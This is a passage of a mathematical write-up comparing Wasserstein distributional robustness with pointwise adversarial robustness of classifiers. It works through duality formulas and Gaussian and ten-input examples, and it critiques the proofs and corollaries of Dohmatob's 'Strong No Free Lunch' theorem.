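For the ten inputs at ε = 1 and p = 2, the attacker can move inputs by squared distances that sum to at most 10. Moving the inputs at distances 1, 1 and 2 uses 1 + 1 + 4 = 6 of this total. The remaining 4 is enough to move 4/9 of the input at distance 3. Together with the input that is already misclassified, this makes 4 + 4/9 errors out of ten, or 44.4%. The dual formula gives the same value at λ = 1/9, where it equals 1/9 + 1/3 = 4/9.

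| Order | Cost of an input at distance 1, 2 and 3 | Distance where spending stops | Worst-case error at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 4 | 57.5% |
| 2 | 1, 4, 9 | 3 | 44.4% |
| 10 | 1, 1,024, 59,049 | 2 | 30.1% |
| ∞ | No shared budget | 1 | 30.0% |

At p = 10, the attacker can convert the two inputs at distance 1 but less than a hundredth of the input at distance 2. At p = ∞, as Le and colleagues note, the problem separates into one decision for each input, and the error is P(D ≤ ε).

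The argument from concavity doesn't extend to p = ∞. When the attacker mixes two plans, the mixture's average movement is the average of theirs, but its largest movement is the larger of theirs. The pointwise error F(ε) therefore need not be concave. In the example it stays at 10% until ε = 1 and then jumps to 30%. Zhang and colleagues treat p = ∞ separately, with a formula that has no penalty on movement and replaces each input's loss with the highest loss within distance ε.

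### Dohmatob's proof of the inequality

Dohmatob's proof equates the worst-case error with P(D ≤ 1/λ*), where λ* is the minimising dual variable, and shows that 1/λ* ≥ ε. These two steps imply that the worst-case error is at least P(D ≤ ε), which is the adversarial error. This bound is correct, but the worst-case error does not always equal P(D ≤ 1/λ*).

The proof begins by computing the best net score of each example, (1 − λD)_+, which is sound for the reasons above. To justify strong duality, Dohmatob points out that the transport cost is nonnegative and lower semicontinuous. Blanchet and Murthy's theorem also requires the error sets to be closed, which Dohmatob doesn't mention in the proof. The theorem of Zhang and colleagues only requires them to be measurable, so it justifies strong duality for every ε > 0 even when they aren't closed.

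Dohmatob next takes λ* to be the unique minimiser. A minimiser exists because the expression is convex in λ and grows without limit as λ does, but it may not be unique. With the ten inputs and ε = 0.7, the budget is exactly enough for the inputs up to distance 3. The slope of the worst-case error drops from 1/3 to 1/4 at that budget, so every λ between 1/4 and 1/3 gives the minimum value of 50%. At λ = 1/3, P(D ≤ 1/λ) is P(D ≤ 3) = 50%, which is correct, but at λ = 1/4 it is P(D ≤ 4) = 60%.

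The worst-case error can differ from P(D ≤ 1/λ*) even when the minimiser λ* is unique. At ε = 1, the only minimiser is 1/4, and P(D ≤ 4) is 60%, but the worst-case error is 57.5%. P(D ≤ 4) includes all the probability of the input at distance 4, while the attacker can move only three quarters of it.

The correct value follows from putting λ* into the dual formula. Let u = 1/λ* be the cut-off distance, and let A = E[D · 1{D < u}] be the average movement needed to convert every input closer than u. Then

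err_1(h, ε) = P(D < u) + (ε − A)/u.

The last term is the error the attacker adds by using the remaining budget on inputs at distance u. If these inputs have mass m > 0, the attacker causes a fraction (ε − A)/(um) of them to be misclassified. In the example, A = 0.7, u = 4 and m = 0.1, so the fraction is 0.3/0.4 = 3/4 and the error is 50% + 7.5%. At ε = 0.7, the formula gives 50% for every choice of λ*. It counts all of the mass at distance 3 when u = 3, and none of the mass at distance 4 when u = 4.

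If no mass lies at the cut-off, the correction vanishes and Dohmatob's equality holds, as in the Gaussian example on the line, where D has a density on the positive numbers. For a finite test set, the cut-off is nearly always one of the D_i, so the equality usually fails. It is off by at most the mass at the cut-off, which is 0.01 percentage points for 10,000 test images with distinct distances.

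The step 1/λ* ≥ ε survives. If λ* is positive, the derivative conditions for a minimum give

E[D · 1{D < u}] ≤ ε ≤ E[D · 1{D ≤ u}].

The left-hand side is what it costs to convert everything closer than u, and the right-hand side adds the inputs at distance u. Dohmatob uses the upper bound on ε. Since D is at most u on the event D ≤ u, this bound is at most u, and so ε ≤ u. If λ* = 0, the upper bound can fail. For the ten inputs the mean of D is 4, so at ε = 5 the attacker has more budget than any attack can use. But the worst-case error is then 100%, and the inequality between the accuracies holds trivially. (If some inputs have infinite D, the worst-case error at λ* = 0 is the probability that D is finite, which is still at least P(D ≤ ε).)

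With the corrected value, the rest of the proof works. If u > ε, every input with D ≤ ε has D < u, so the worst-case error is at least P(D < u) ≥ P(D ≤ ε). If u = ε, the upper bound on ε can hold only if D = ε for almost every input. The budget is then large enough to cause all of them to be misclassified, and both errors are 100%.

A shorter argument from the same formula avoids the cut-off altogether. If D ≤ ε, then λε + (1 − λD)_+ is at least λε + 1 − λD ≥ 1 for every λ ≥ 0. If D > ε, the expression is at least 0. Taking the average over all examples gives

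λε + E[(1 − λD)_+] ≥ P(D ≤ ε) for every λ ≥ 0.

The minimum over λ is therefore also at least P(D ≤ ε), and by strong duality this minimum is the worst-case error.

### The robustness curve determines every distributional accuracy

At ε = 1, the pointwise attack in the inclusion proof moves the ten inputs by only 0.2 on average. Duality shows where the distributional attacker uses the remaining 0.8 of the allowed average movement.

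The duality formula depends on the classifier and the data only through the distribution of D, whose cumulative distribution function is the robustness curve F. The curve therefore determines dacc_p(h, ε) for every order p and every radius ε > 0, so two classifiers with the same curve have the same distributional accuracy even if they make errors on entirely different inputs. The input dimension, the number of classes and the shape of the decision boundary affect this accuracy only through F.

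The W_1 errors at all radii also determine F. The budget needed to reach an error e greater than the clean error is e times the mean distance to error among the closest share e of the inputs. Ho-Nguyen and Wright express this quantity through the conditional value-at-risk. For the ten inputs, reaching 60% takes 0.6 × (0 + 1 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4)/6 = 1.1, as in the table. As e grows, the budget increases at a rate equal to the distance to error of the next input to be converted, so the whole curve of budgets determines the distribution of D. A single value of F doesn't determine the W_1 error, because the attacker may move some inputs farther than ε.

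Le and colleagues observe that allocating the mass is tractable once the distances are known. For neural networks, approximate distances still give bounds on the worst-case error. Minimum-norm attacks never underestimate D, so applying the knapsack rule to the distances they find gives an attack within the budget, and its error is a lower bound on the worst-case error. Certified lower bounds on D give an upper bound, because (1 − λD)_+ never decreases as D shrinks. The upper bound holds for any λ ≥ 0, even one that is not optimal.

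Suppose an attack on the ten inputs finds an error at distance 5 for the input whose nearest error is at distance 2. The budget of 1 is then enough to move the inputs at distances 1, 1, 3 and 4, and a fifth of an input at distance 5, to errors, which gives a lower bound of 52%. If a certificate guarantees only half of each true distance, the dual formula at λ = 1/3 gives an upper bound of 76.7%. The true worst-case error, 57.5%, lies between these bounds.

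## How far distributional accuracy falls below adversarial accuracy

At the same radius ε, the gap acc_ε(h) − dacc_p(h, ε) can be anywhere from 0 to almost 100 percentage points. Suppose ε = 1 and every input is at distance D = 1.01 from the nearest error. The pointwise attacker cannot reach any error, so the adversarial accuracy is 100%. The W_1 attacker can move 1/1.01 of the mass to errors, which leaves an accuracy of about 1%. If instead half of the inputs have D = 0 and the other half have D = 100, the adversarial accuracy is 50% and the W_1 accuracy is 49%.

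For p = 1, the gap is positive whenever some correctly classified inputs are more than ε, but still a finite distance, from an error. The pointwise attack leaves an average movement of at least ε × acc_ε(h) unused, and the W_1 attacker can use it to move those inputs. The size of the gap depends on how many inputs lie just beyond ε.

### The Gaussian example

The following figures for the Gaussian example are calculated directly from the duality formula, not taken from published results. The classes are symmetric, so we consider only the positive class, where inputs follow N(2,1) and D = X for positive X.

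The W_1 attacker moves every input closer than some cut-off u to the boundary. With ε = 0.5, the cut-off is the value at which this uses the whole budget:

∫ from 0 to u of x φ(x − 2) dx = 0.5,

where φ is the standard normal density. Inputs below 0 are already errors and cost nothing. Substituting z = x − 2 gives

2[Φ(u − 2) − Φ(−2)] + φ(2) − φ(u − 2) = 0.5.

The left-hand side rises from 0.495 at u = 1.85 to 0.502 at u = 1.86, and the solution is u ≈ 1.857. The worst-case error is the share of inputs below this point, Φ(−0.143) ≈ 44.3%. *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport* (2016) treats the worst-case probability of an arbitrary set in the same way and applies the result to ruin probabilities.

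For W_2, the integrand is x² φ(x − 2) and the budget is 0.5² = 0.25. The cut-off falls to about 1.43 and the error to 28.3%.

| Order p | Largest movement | Share of inputs moved | Worst-case error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.86 | 42.0% | 44.3% | 55.7% |
| 2 | 1.43 | 26.0% | 28.3% | 71.7% |
| 10 | 0.78 | about 9% | about 11% | about 89% |
| ∞ | 0.50 | 4.4% | 6.7% | 93.3% |

At ε = 0.5, distributional accuracy is 37.6 percentage points below adversarial accuracy for W_1 and 21.6 points below for W_2. The errors at other radii are as follows.

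| Radius ε | Pointwise error | W_2 error | W_1 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.9% | 8.4% | 17.4% |
| 0.5 | 6.7% | 28.3% | 44.3% |
| 1 | 15.9% | 52.5% | 67.6% |
| 2 | 50.0% | 93.7% | 99.8% |

Neural networks show gaps of a similar size. For one CIFAR-10 model, the strongest attacks that Le and colleagues tried reduced accuracy from 84.6% on clean images to 55.5% at p = ∞, 25.2% at p = 2 and 12.9% at p = 1.

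### Small budgets

At ε = 0.1, the pointwise attacker adds 0.6 percentage points to the clean error of 2.3%, while the W_1 attacker adds about 15 points. The ratio of the W_1 increase to the pointwise increase grows without limit as ε shrinks.

To see why, suppose that D has a density close to f just above zero. The pointwise attacker converts the inputs with 0 < D ≤ ε, which adds about fε to the error. The W_1 attacker converts inputs up to a cut-off u, at a cost of about ∫ from 0 to u of t f dt = fu²/2. Setting this equal to ε gives u = √(2ε/f), and the added error is

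fu = √(2fε).

For a general finite order, the cost is fu^(p+1)/(p + 1) and the budget is ε^p. Solving for u gives an added error of about

(p + 1)^(1/(p+1)) × (fε)^(p/(p+1)).

The exponent of ε is 1/2 for p = 1 and 2/3 for p = 2, and it approaches 1 as p grows. Dividing ε by four therefore divides the added pointwise error by four but only halves the added W_1 error.

In the Gaussian example, f = φ(2) ≈ 0.054. At ε = 0.001, the approximations give an added error of 0.005 percentage points for the pointwise attacker, 0.21 for W_2 and 1.04 for W_1. The exact W_1 figure is higher, at 1.10, because the density of D rises with distance from the boundary. At ε = 0.01, the W_1 approximation gives 3.3 points, while the exact value is 3.9.

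For a smooth loss, which changes at a bounded rate with the input, Bai and colleagues give a first-order approximation in which the worst-case average loss rises by εΥ. For p = ∞, Υ is the average size of the loss's gradient with respect to the input, and for p = 2 it is the root mean square size. At small radii the two increases therefore differ by a fixed factor, which is 1 if the gradient has the same size everywhere. The error count, however, jumps from 0 to 1 at the boundary, so moving an input at distance D to the boundary adds 1/D errors per unit of movement, which grows without limit as D approaches 0.

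In 2022, Yang and Gao studied Wasserstein robustness with zero-one loss, which counts errors. According to Le and colleagues, Yang and Gao relate the penalty that the worst case adds to the ordinary error (the regularisation effect) to the radius and to the density near the decision boundary. The expressions above depend on the same two quantities, the radius ε and the density f of the data near the boundary, measured by distance to error.

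The fractional powers affect the choice of a radius meant to allow for sampling error. *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) calls a radius proportional to 1/√n the canonical choice, where n is the number of training examples. With this radius, the worst-case loss on the sample bounds the true loss, up to a smaller remainder. A much smaller radius is enough for the error count of a fixed classifier, because the sampling error of an error rate is of order 1/√n, and √(2fε) reaches that size when ε is of order 1/n. With W_2, the radius needed is of order n^(−3/4).

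In the Gaussian example with n = 10,000, the standard error of the measured error rate is about 0.15 percentage points. A W_1 radius of 0.00002 adds that much to the error, and a radius of 1/√n = 0.01 adds 3.9 points, about 26 times the standard error.

The square-root law holds only if there is probability mass arbitrarily close to the boundary. If the nearest correctly classified inputs are at a distance η > 0, the pointwise attacker adds no error until ε reaches η, and the W_1 attacker adds at most ε/η. Every finite test set has such a gap, which is why Ho-Nguyen and Wright found a linear increase at very small radii. But with 10,000 Gaussian examples, the closest correctly classified input is typically about 0.002 from the boundary, so the linear range ends at a radius of about 0.0000002, far below any radius of practical interest.

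### Bounds from adversarial accuracy at a larger radius

Adversarial accuracy at ε alone gives no positive guarantee of distributional accuracy at ε, as the inputs with D = 1.01 showed. Adversarial accuracy at a larger radius does give one. For every u > 0,

F(ε) ≤ err_1(h, ε) ≤ F(u) + ε/u.

The left-hand inequality is the central inequality. For the right-hand one, Markov's inequality implies that any attack whose average movement is at most ε moves at most a share ε/u of the mass by u or more. Any errors in the rest of the mass must come from inputs with D < u, which make up at most F(u) of the total.

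A classifier with an adversarial error of 5% at radius 1, for instance, has a W_1 error of at most 10% at radius 0.05. The radius has to be 20 times smaller because an adversary could use the whole budget to move a twentieth of the inputs by 1. At order p, the second term of the bound becomes (ε/u)^p, which is smaller than ε/u when ε < u and p > 1, so the same 10% guarantee holds up to a radius of 0.22 for p = 2 and 0.74 for p = 10.

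Nobody can improve the W_1 bound knowing only F(u). If a share F(u) of the inputs has D = 0 and all others lie just beyond u, the worst-case error comes as close to F(u) + ε/u as one likes, provided that this sum is at most 1. With more of the robustness curve, one can do better. Since E[(u − D)_+] equals the area under F from 0 to u, the duality formula with λ = 1/u becomes

err_1(h, ε) = min over u > 0 of { (1/u) ∫ from 0 to u of F(t) dt + ε/u }.

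If the minimum lies at λ = 0, it becomes a limit as u grows. The exact formula thus replaces F(u) in the simple bound with the average of F from 0 to u. In the Gaussian example at ε = 0.5, the simple bound is tightest near u = 1.27, where it is 62.6%. The exact formula reaches its minimum of 44.3% at u = 1.86, where the average of F is 17.4% and ε/u adds 26.9%.

Even a few points of the curve help. Suppose one knows only that the adversarial errors at radii 0.5, 1 and 2 are 6.7%, 15.9% and 50%. F never decreases, so its average up to radius 2 is at most

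0.25 × 6.7% + 0.25 × 15.9% + 0.5 × 50% = 30.6%.

Adding 0.5/2 = 25% gives an upper bound of 55.6% on the W_1 error. For a neural network, this calculation requires certified upper bounds on the adversarial errors, because an attack may underestimate them.

### The budget at which accuracy reaches zero

An upper bound on distributional accuracy follows from the mean distance to error. Suppose that E[D] is finite and positive and that ε is at most E[D]. The attacker moves each input to its nearest error point with probability ε/E[D], regardless of how far away that point is. The average movement is (ε/E[D]) × E[D] = ε, so the attack is within the budget. It turns a share ε/E[D] of the correct predictions into errors, and therefore

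dacc_1(h, ε) ≤ acc(h) × (1 − ε/E[D]).

The same result follows because the worst-case error is a concave function of the budget. The error is at least the clean error when the budget is zero and equals 100% when the budget is E[D], so between these budgets it lies on or above the straight line from the clean error to 100%. The bound is exact if all correctly classified inputs are equally far from an error. Otherwise the attacker can push the error above the line by starting with the inputs nearest to an error.

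For the Gaussian classifier, E[D] is 2.01, and the bound at ε = 0.5 is 97.7% × (1 − 0.5/2.01) = 73.4%. The true distributionally robust accuracy, 55.7%, is well below this bound, but the bound is much closer to it than the adversarial accuracy of 93.3% is. Starting from the pointwise attack gives a tighter bound. That attack moves inputs by an average of 0.0126 and leaves 93.3% of the predictions correct. The attacker can then use the remaining 0.4874 to move a random fraction of the inputs that are still classified correctly. Moving all of them would take 2.0085 − 0.0126 = 1.9959, so the accuracy falls to at most 93.3% × (1 − 0.4874/1.9959) = 70.5%.

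The W_1 accuracy first reaches zero at ε = E[D], because turning every input into an error takes an average movement of at least E[D]. For order p, the accuracy reaches zero at (E[D^p])^(1/p), which is 2.23 for W_2 in the Gaussian example. Adversarial accuracy reaches zero only when the radius covers the farthest input, so it stays positive at every radius in the Gaussian example, where D is unbounded.

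*Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models* (2024) states more generally that once the radius reaches a critical value, at least one loss function in the class under study has a worst-case average equal to its maximum. For the error count of a single classifier, the maximum is 1 and the critical radius is E[D].

### Whether the two radii are comparable

ε limits how far each input can move in adversarial accuracy, but it limits only the average movement in W_1 accuracy. In the Gaussian example with ε = 0.5, the W_1 attacker therefore moves inputs about forty times as far on average as the pointwise attacker.

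It makes sense to compare distributional and adversarial accuracy at the same ε because the W_1 attacker can then do anything the pointwise attacker can. Any upper bound on adversarial accuracy is therefore also an upper bound on distributional accuracy. This would not hold if one shrank the distributional radius to make the attackers more equal.

The gap disappears when both attackers have the same average movement, so the freedom to distribute movement unevenly need not explain the whole gap. The pointwise attack at radius u causes misclassification of the inputs that need the least movement, those with D ≤ u, and a W_1 attacker with the same average movement would target the same inputs. The W_1 error at radius E[D · 1{D ≤ u}] is therefore exactly F(u), the pointwise error at radius u. The same argument works for Wasserstein distances of any finite order.

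| Pointwise radius | Error | W_2 radius with the same error | W_1 radius with the same error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.7% | 0.067 | 0.013 |
| 1 | 15.9% | 0.25 | 0.084 |
| 2 | 50.0% | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 84.1% | 1.73 | 1.45 |

The pointwise and W_1 errors of one classifier thus take the same values at different radii. Even for this one classifier, no constant factor converts one radius to the other, because the W_1 radius is a fortieth of the pointwise radius in the first row and about half of it in the last.

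The scales also differ between classifiers, so the two measures can rank classifiers differently at the same ε. In the earlier example, every input has D = 1 under classifier A, while under classifier B a fifth of the inputs have D = 0.3 and the rest have D = 3. At ε = 0.5, A has an adversarial accuracy of 100% and B has 80%. The W_1 attacker reduces A to 50%. Against B, it uses 0.06 of its budget on the inputs at distance 0.3 and the other 0.44 on inputs at distance 3, which causes errors on a further 14.7% of all inputs and leaves an accuracy of 65.3%. B is ahead under W_1 at every radius between 0.27 and 2.46, where its accuracy reaches zero. Matching average movements would give A and B different W_1 radii, so they would no longer be tested on the same ball of distributions.

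Some work avoids the question by using the two radii for different purposes. In *Distributionally and Adversarially Robust Logistic Regression via Intersecting Wasserstein Balls*, Selvi, Kreačić and colleagues (2024) use a radius α for attacks on individual inputs after deployment and a W_1 radius ε for the distance between the finite training sample and the true distribution. These are different quantities, so there is no reason for them to be equal.

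The pointwise attack shortens each distance to error from D to (D − α)_+, and the distributional shift then acts on the shortened distances. In the Gaussian example with α = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, the two together give a worst-case error of 12.2%, compared with 6.7% for the pointwise attack alone and 6.1% for the distributional shift alone.

Using the same radius ε for both accuracies is therefore appropriate for turning a bound on one into a bound on the other. It is a poor way to judge how much worse distributional shifts are than pointwise attacks, because the gap depends mainly on the extra movement that distributional shifts are allowed at the same ε.

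### Labels after long movements

Keeping an example's label fixed is reasonable when no input moves farther than a small ε. The W_1 attacker can move some inputs much farther, and their original labels may then no longer be correct.

In the Gaussian example with equally common classes, the odds that an input at x is positive are e^(4x) to 1. At ε = 0.5, the pointwise attacker moves positive inputs that start within 0.5 of the boundary, where the odds are at most 7.4 to 1. The W_1 attacker moves inputs from as far as 1.86, where the odds are about 1,700 to 1. Both attackers move inputs to 0, where an input is as likely to be negative as positive. Counting a prediction there as wrong is questionable for either attacker, but the W_1 attacker moves far more examples there, including many whose labels were almost certain before the move.

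Every image with pixel values from 0 to 1 is within an ℓ_∞ distance of 0.5 of a uniform mid-grey image. Le and colleagues evaluate CIFAR-10 models at ε = 8/255, and a W_1 attacker with this budget could turn 16/255 ≈ 6.3% of all images into the same grey rectangle, which shows no object from any class. The classifier gives this rectangle one label, so the attacker can choose images with other labels, and each one counts as an error. In practice, a network usually makes errors on inputs much closer to the original images, and the attacker will use those first. The attacker has to move inputs farther when the network is more robust, so the objection matters most for the most robust classifiers.

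One remedy is to use a higher order p. Bai and colleagues describe p as an index of flexibility between images, and they mainly study p = 2 and p = ∞. At p = 2, the attacker above could turn only 0.4% of the images grey, and at p = 10, less than one in a trillion. But no finite order sets an absolute limit on how far an image can move, and a higher order also weakens the guarantee against real shifts in which a few inputs change a lot.

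Another is to forbid movements longer than some r, chosen so that labels remain true up to that distance, while keeping the limit ε on the average. The worst case then has a simple form. The attacker still converts the nearest inputs first and stops when either the budget runs out or the next input is farther away than r. The error is therefore

min{ err_1(h, ε), F(r) }.

With ε = 0.5 and r = 1 in the Gaussian example, the cap stops the attacker at an error of 15.9%, after using only 0.084 of the 0.5 budget. With r = 2, the budget runs out first, and the error is 44.3%, the same as without the cap. The capped accuracy is always the higher of the ordinary W_1 accuracy at ε and the adversarial accuracy at r. This measure requires no new theory, but it does require choosing r, and for photographs the distance at which a label stops being true varies from image to image.

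Adjusting the penalty for changing a label does not ensure that an unchanged label still fits the input at its new position. Selvi and colleagues allow the label to change at a finite penalty κ, which only gives the attacker another way to cause errors.

The objection is also weaker when Q represents new data rather than altered copies of old data. If a classifier trained on photographs of cats from one city is used in another, the coupling pairs each old photograph with a different new one, and the two may be far apart in pixel distance even though both show cats. If the shift has a W_1 distance of at most ε and preserves the class frequencies, the classifier's accuracy on the new photographs is at least dacc_1(h, ε). The ball also contains distributions with false labels, but these can only lower the minimum, so the guarantee still holds. Because of them, however, a low distributional accuracy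 does not imply that the classifier would fail on some correctly labelled distribution in the ball.

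## Limits for classifiers that make some errors

A classifier's robustness curve determines all of its distributional accuracies, but it does not show how good a better classifier's curve could be. For some data distributions, robustness has a limit that depends only on the clean error, not on the shape of the error set. This limit comes from concentration of measure, the property that nearly all mass lies close to any set with non-negligible mass. If the data distribution has this property and a classifier is wrong on 1% of inputs, almost every input is close to a misclassified one.

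Dohmatob's "Strong No Free Lunch" theorem, the main result of *Generalized No Free Lunch Theorem for Adversarial Robustness* (ICML 2019), turns this idea into a bound on accuracy. It applies to one class at a time. Let μ be the class-conditional distribution P_k, let B be the error set B(h,k), and let err = μ(B) be the clean error on that class.

### Talagrand's inequality

The theorem assumes that μ satisfies a transport inequality named after Michel Talagrand. The property T_2(σ²) means that

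W_2(ν, μ) ≤ σ √(2 KL(ν‖μ))

for every distribution ν that has a density with respect to μ. Here KL(ν‖μ) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average under ν of the logarithm of the density ratio dν/dμ. (Dohmatob's definition takes the average under μ by mistake, but the proofs use the correct one.)

Under T_2, a mild reweighting can't shift mass over a long distance. The normal distributions N(2,1) and N(1.5,1) from the first section have a divergence of 0.125, so the inequality with σ = 1 gives W_2 ≤ √0.25 = 0.5. Their actual W_2 distance is also 0.5, so the inequality would fail with a smaller σ for a normal distribution with standard deviation 1.

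The inequality fails for every σ when the distribution has two separate clusters. Suppose half of the mass is at 0 and half at 1, and ν is the result of moving a small mass δ from one point to the other. Then W_2 = √δ, and the divergence is about 2δ². The right-hand side is therefore about 2σδ, which is less than √δ when δ is small enough.

### Marton's blow-up lemma

A lemma by Katalin Marton turns T_2 into a statement about neighbourhoods of sets. Fix a radius ε and let A be the set of points farther than ε from B. If A has no mass, almost every input is within ε of an error and there is nothing to prove. Otherwise, let μ_B and μ_A be the distribution μ conditioned on B and on A. The proof has four steps.

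1. The density of μ_B relative to μ is 1/μ(B) on B and zero elsewhere, so KL(μ_B‖μ) = log(1/μ(B)). In the same way, KL(μ_A‖μ) = log(1/μ(A)).
2. By T_2, W_2(μ_B, μ) ≤ σ√(2 log(1/μ(B))) and W_2(μ_A, μ) ≤ σ√(2 log(1/μ(A))).
3. Every point of A is more than ε away from B. Any coupling of μ_A and μ_B therefore moves all of the mass by more than ε, and W_2(μ_A, μ_B) ≥ ε.
4. By the triangle inequality, ε ≤ σ√(2 log(1/μ(B))) + σ√(2 log(1/μ(A))).

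Since B is the error set, μ(B) is the clean error and μ(A) is the adversarial accuracy at radius ε. Define

ε_h = σ √(2 log(1/err)).

Solving the last inequality for μ(A) gives the theorem. For every ε ≥ ε_h,

acc_ε(h) ≤ exp(−(ε − ε_h)² / 2σ²).

For ε below ε_h, the theorem gives only the trivial bound, which is the clean accuracy. At ε = 2ε_h, the bound equals err, so a classifier with 99% accuracy on clean inputs has at most 1% accuracy under attack.

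The critical radius ε_h grows very slowly as the classifier improves. It is 2.15σ for an error rate of 10%, 3.03σ for 1%, 3.72σ for 0.1% and 5.26σ for one in a million. In high dimensions, these distances are short compared with the length of a typical input or the distance between two inputs. For the standard normal distribution in 10,000 dimensions, where σ = 1, an input typically has length 100 and two inputs typically lie 141 apart.

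The theorem also limits how much clean error a classifier can have if it is to reach a given level of robustness. To keep at least 50% accuracy at a radius of 5σ, a classifier needs a clean error rate below 0.067%.

### Distributions that satisfy the inequality

Dohmatob collects several families with known constants, most of them from earlier work such as Otto and Villani's on curvature and Djellout and colleagues' on Lipschitz maps.

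| Distribution of inputs in the class | σ |
|---|---|
| Normal, with any covariance matrix | Standard deviation in the widest direction |
| Density e^(−v) on ℝ^p, where v has second derivative at least 1/s² in every direction | s |
| Uniform on a p-dimensional sphere of radius r | r/√(p − 1) |
| Uniform on the cube [0,1]^p | 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.40 |
| Output of a map that stretches distances at most L times, applied to a T_2(s²) distribution | Ls |

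Dohmatob's slides for the ICML talk also cover product distributions. If independent components each satisfy T_2 with the same constant, their joint distribution satisfies it with that constant under the ℓ_2 distance, which is why the constant for the cube doesn't grow with p. If a density that satisfies the inequality is multiplied by a factor whose largest value is R times its smallest, the new density still satisfies it, and σ rises at most R-fold.

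A log-concave density is not enough for the theorem, although the paper's abstract says it is. The theorem relies on a stronger curvature condition, given in the second row of the table (on a curved space, the curvature of the space counts towards it). For example, the Laplace density ½e^(−|x|) is log-concave but does not satisfy T_2 for any σ. If the errors are the inputs above some large t, their probability is e^(−t)/2, and half of all inputs are at least t away from them. If the theorem applied, this distance could grow only like √t.

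The last row covers a popular model of photographs, in which a generator network turns Gaussian noise into images. Dohmatob uses this model to include 2018 results by Fawzi and colleagues. But the guaranteed L for a network is the product of the norms of its layers. If each of ten layers can double a distance, L is 1,024, and the bound then starts at a radius too large to be of practical interest.

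Distance on a sphere or another curved surface is measured along the surface. The straight line between two points is never longer than a path between them, so the same bound holds for ordinary ℓ_2 attacks.

### The bound for distributional accuracy

By the central inequality, the theorem's bound also holds for distributional accuracy at the same radius, for every order p. Dohmatob states the W_1 case as a corollary. The corollary is correct, but the theorem contains a much stronger result about W_1.

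Besides the bound on accuracy, the theorem bounds the mean distance to error. The mean of D is the integral of P(D > t) over all t ≥ 0. Up to ε_h this probability is at most 1, and beyond ε_h the theorem limits it, so

E[D] ≤ ε_h + ∫ from 0 to ∞ of exp(−s²/2σ²) ds = σ ( √(2 log(1/err)) + √(π/2) ).

The W_1 accuracy is zero at this radius, because the mean distance to error is the W_1 budget at which accuracy reaches zero. The corollary's exponential bound is much weaker there. The radius exceeds ε_h by σ√(π/2), so the bound equals e^(−π/4), or 45.6%, for every σ and every error rate.

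The printed mean-distance bound lacks a factor of 2 under the first root. The factor is present in the paper's introduction and its application to spheres, but is missing from the last line of the proof. The same error is also in Dohmatob's slides from June and October 2019. Without the factor, the bound is false for very accurate classifiers. For example, if the class is standard normal and the errors form a half-space with probability 10^(−8), the mean distance to error is 5.61, which exceeds the printed bound of 5.55.

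The second step of Marton's proof improves this further. The distribution μ_B consists entirely of errors, so the classifier has zero accuracy on it, and by T_2 it lies within W_2 distance ε_h of μ. The W_1 and W_2 accuracies on the class are therefore both zero at ε_h, and the term √(π/2) is unnecessary. The bound for the pointwise attacker only begins to take effect at this radius.

To keep any accuracy at a W_2 radius of 5σ, a classifier must have a clean error rate below e^(−12.5), about 0.0004%. If all classes share one W_1 budget, overall accuracy is zero once the budget reaches the average of the classes' critical radii, weighted by class frequency.

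We can see how loose the bounds are from a standard normal class where the classifier's errors form the half-space x_1 ≥ 2.326, which has probability 1%. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a half-space has the smallest neighbourhood, at every radius, of all sets with the same normal probability. So no classifier with a 1% error rate on this class can have a higher accuracy than the values in the last two columns of the table.

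| Radius ε | Theorem's bound on both accuracies | Adversarial accuracy | W_1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 90.8% | 40.5% |
| 2 | 99% | 62.8% | 7.9% |
| 2.33 | 99% | 49.9% | 0% |
| 3.03 | 99% | 24.1% | 0% |
| 4.29 | 46% | 2.5% | 0% |
| 6.07 | 1% | 0.01% | 0% |

The mean distance to error here is 2.33. At that radius, the pointwise attacker still fails on half of the inputs, while the W_1 attacker has enough budget to cause errors on all of them. The bound from T_2 gives 3.03 as the radius where W_1 accuracy reaches zero, and the bound with the extra term gives 4.29.

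### Classifiers with very few errors

If err is zero, ε_h is infinite and the theorem is vacuous. Dohmatob concedes in the slides for an October 2019 talk, *Limits on Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, that "the theory fails for perfect classifiers". As a trivial example, a classifier that answers "cat" for every input is perfectly robust on cats but wrong on everything else.

In the two-spheres problem of Gilmer and colleagues (2018), the two classes lie on concentric spheres, and the task is to tell which sphere an input came from. Suppose the spheres have dimension 10,001 and radii 1 and 1.3. On the inner sphere σ = 0.01, so any classifier that is wrong on 1% of it has a mean distance to error of at most 0.03. But a classifier that checks whether the length of the input exceeds 1.15 makes no errors. Every input is 0.15 from its boundary, which is at least five times the mean distance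 for a classifier that is wrong on 1% of the inner sphere.

Perfect classifiers are rare, but the theorem is also uninformative when the error rate is merely tiny compared with the spread of the data. Take two normal classes with standard deviation 1 whose means are 20 apart. A classifier with its boundary halfway between them has an error rate of about 10^(−23), which gives ε_h = 10.3. Its adversarial accuracy falls to 50% at a radius of 10. This is consistent with the theorem, but a classifier is not fragile if an attacker has to move inputs halfway to the other class.

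A test set can't show that a network never makes errors. Even if the network classifies 10,000 examples of a class correctly, its true error rate on that class could still be 0.03%, for which the critical radius is 4.0σ. It is therefore realistic to assume that trained networks make some errors. Whether 4.0σ is a small distance depends on the data and the norm.

### The ℓ_∞ corollary

Attacks on image classifiers usually use the ℓ_∞ norm. For inputs with p coordinates, Dohmatob derives a corollary in which all distances shrink by a factor of √p:

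acc_ε(h) ≤ exp(−(p/2σ²)(ε − ε_h/√p)²) for ε ≥ ε_h/√p.

Dohmatob concludes from it in the ICML slides that there is an "inherent vulnerability" to ℓ_∞ changes of size proportional to 1/√p, "largely independent of classifier". The October 2019 slides contain the same corollary, which is false.

Let μ be the standard normal distribution in 10,000 dimensions, and suppose the classifier is wrong exactly where x_1 ≥ 2. The clean error is 2.3%, so ε_h = 2.75 and ε_h/√p = 0.0275. At ε = 0.1 the exponent is −5,000 × 0.0725², and the corollary gives an upper bound on accuracy of e^(−26), a few parts in a trillion. But only the first coordinate matters, and an attacker can raise it by at most 0.1. The classifier therefore stays correct whenever x_1 < 1.9, which has probability 97.1%.

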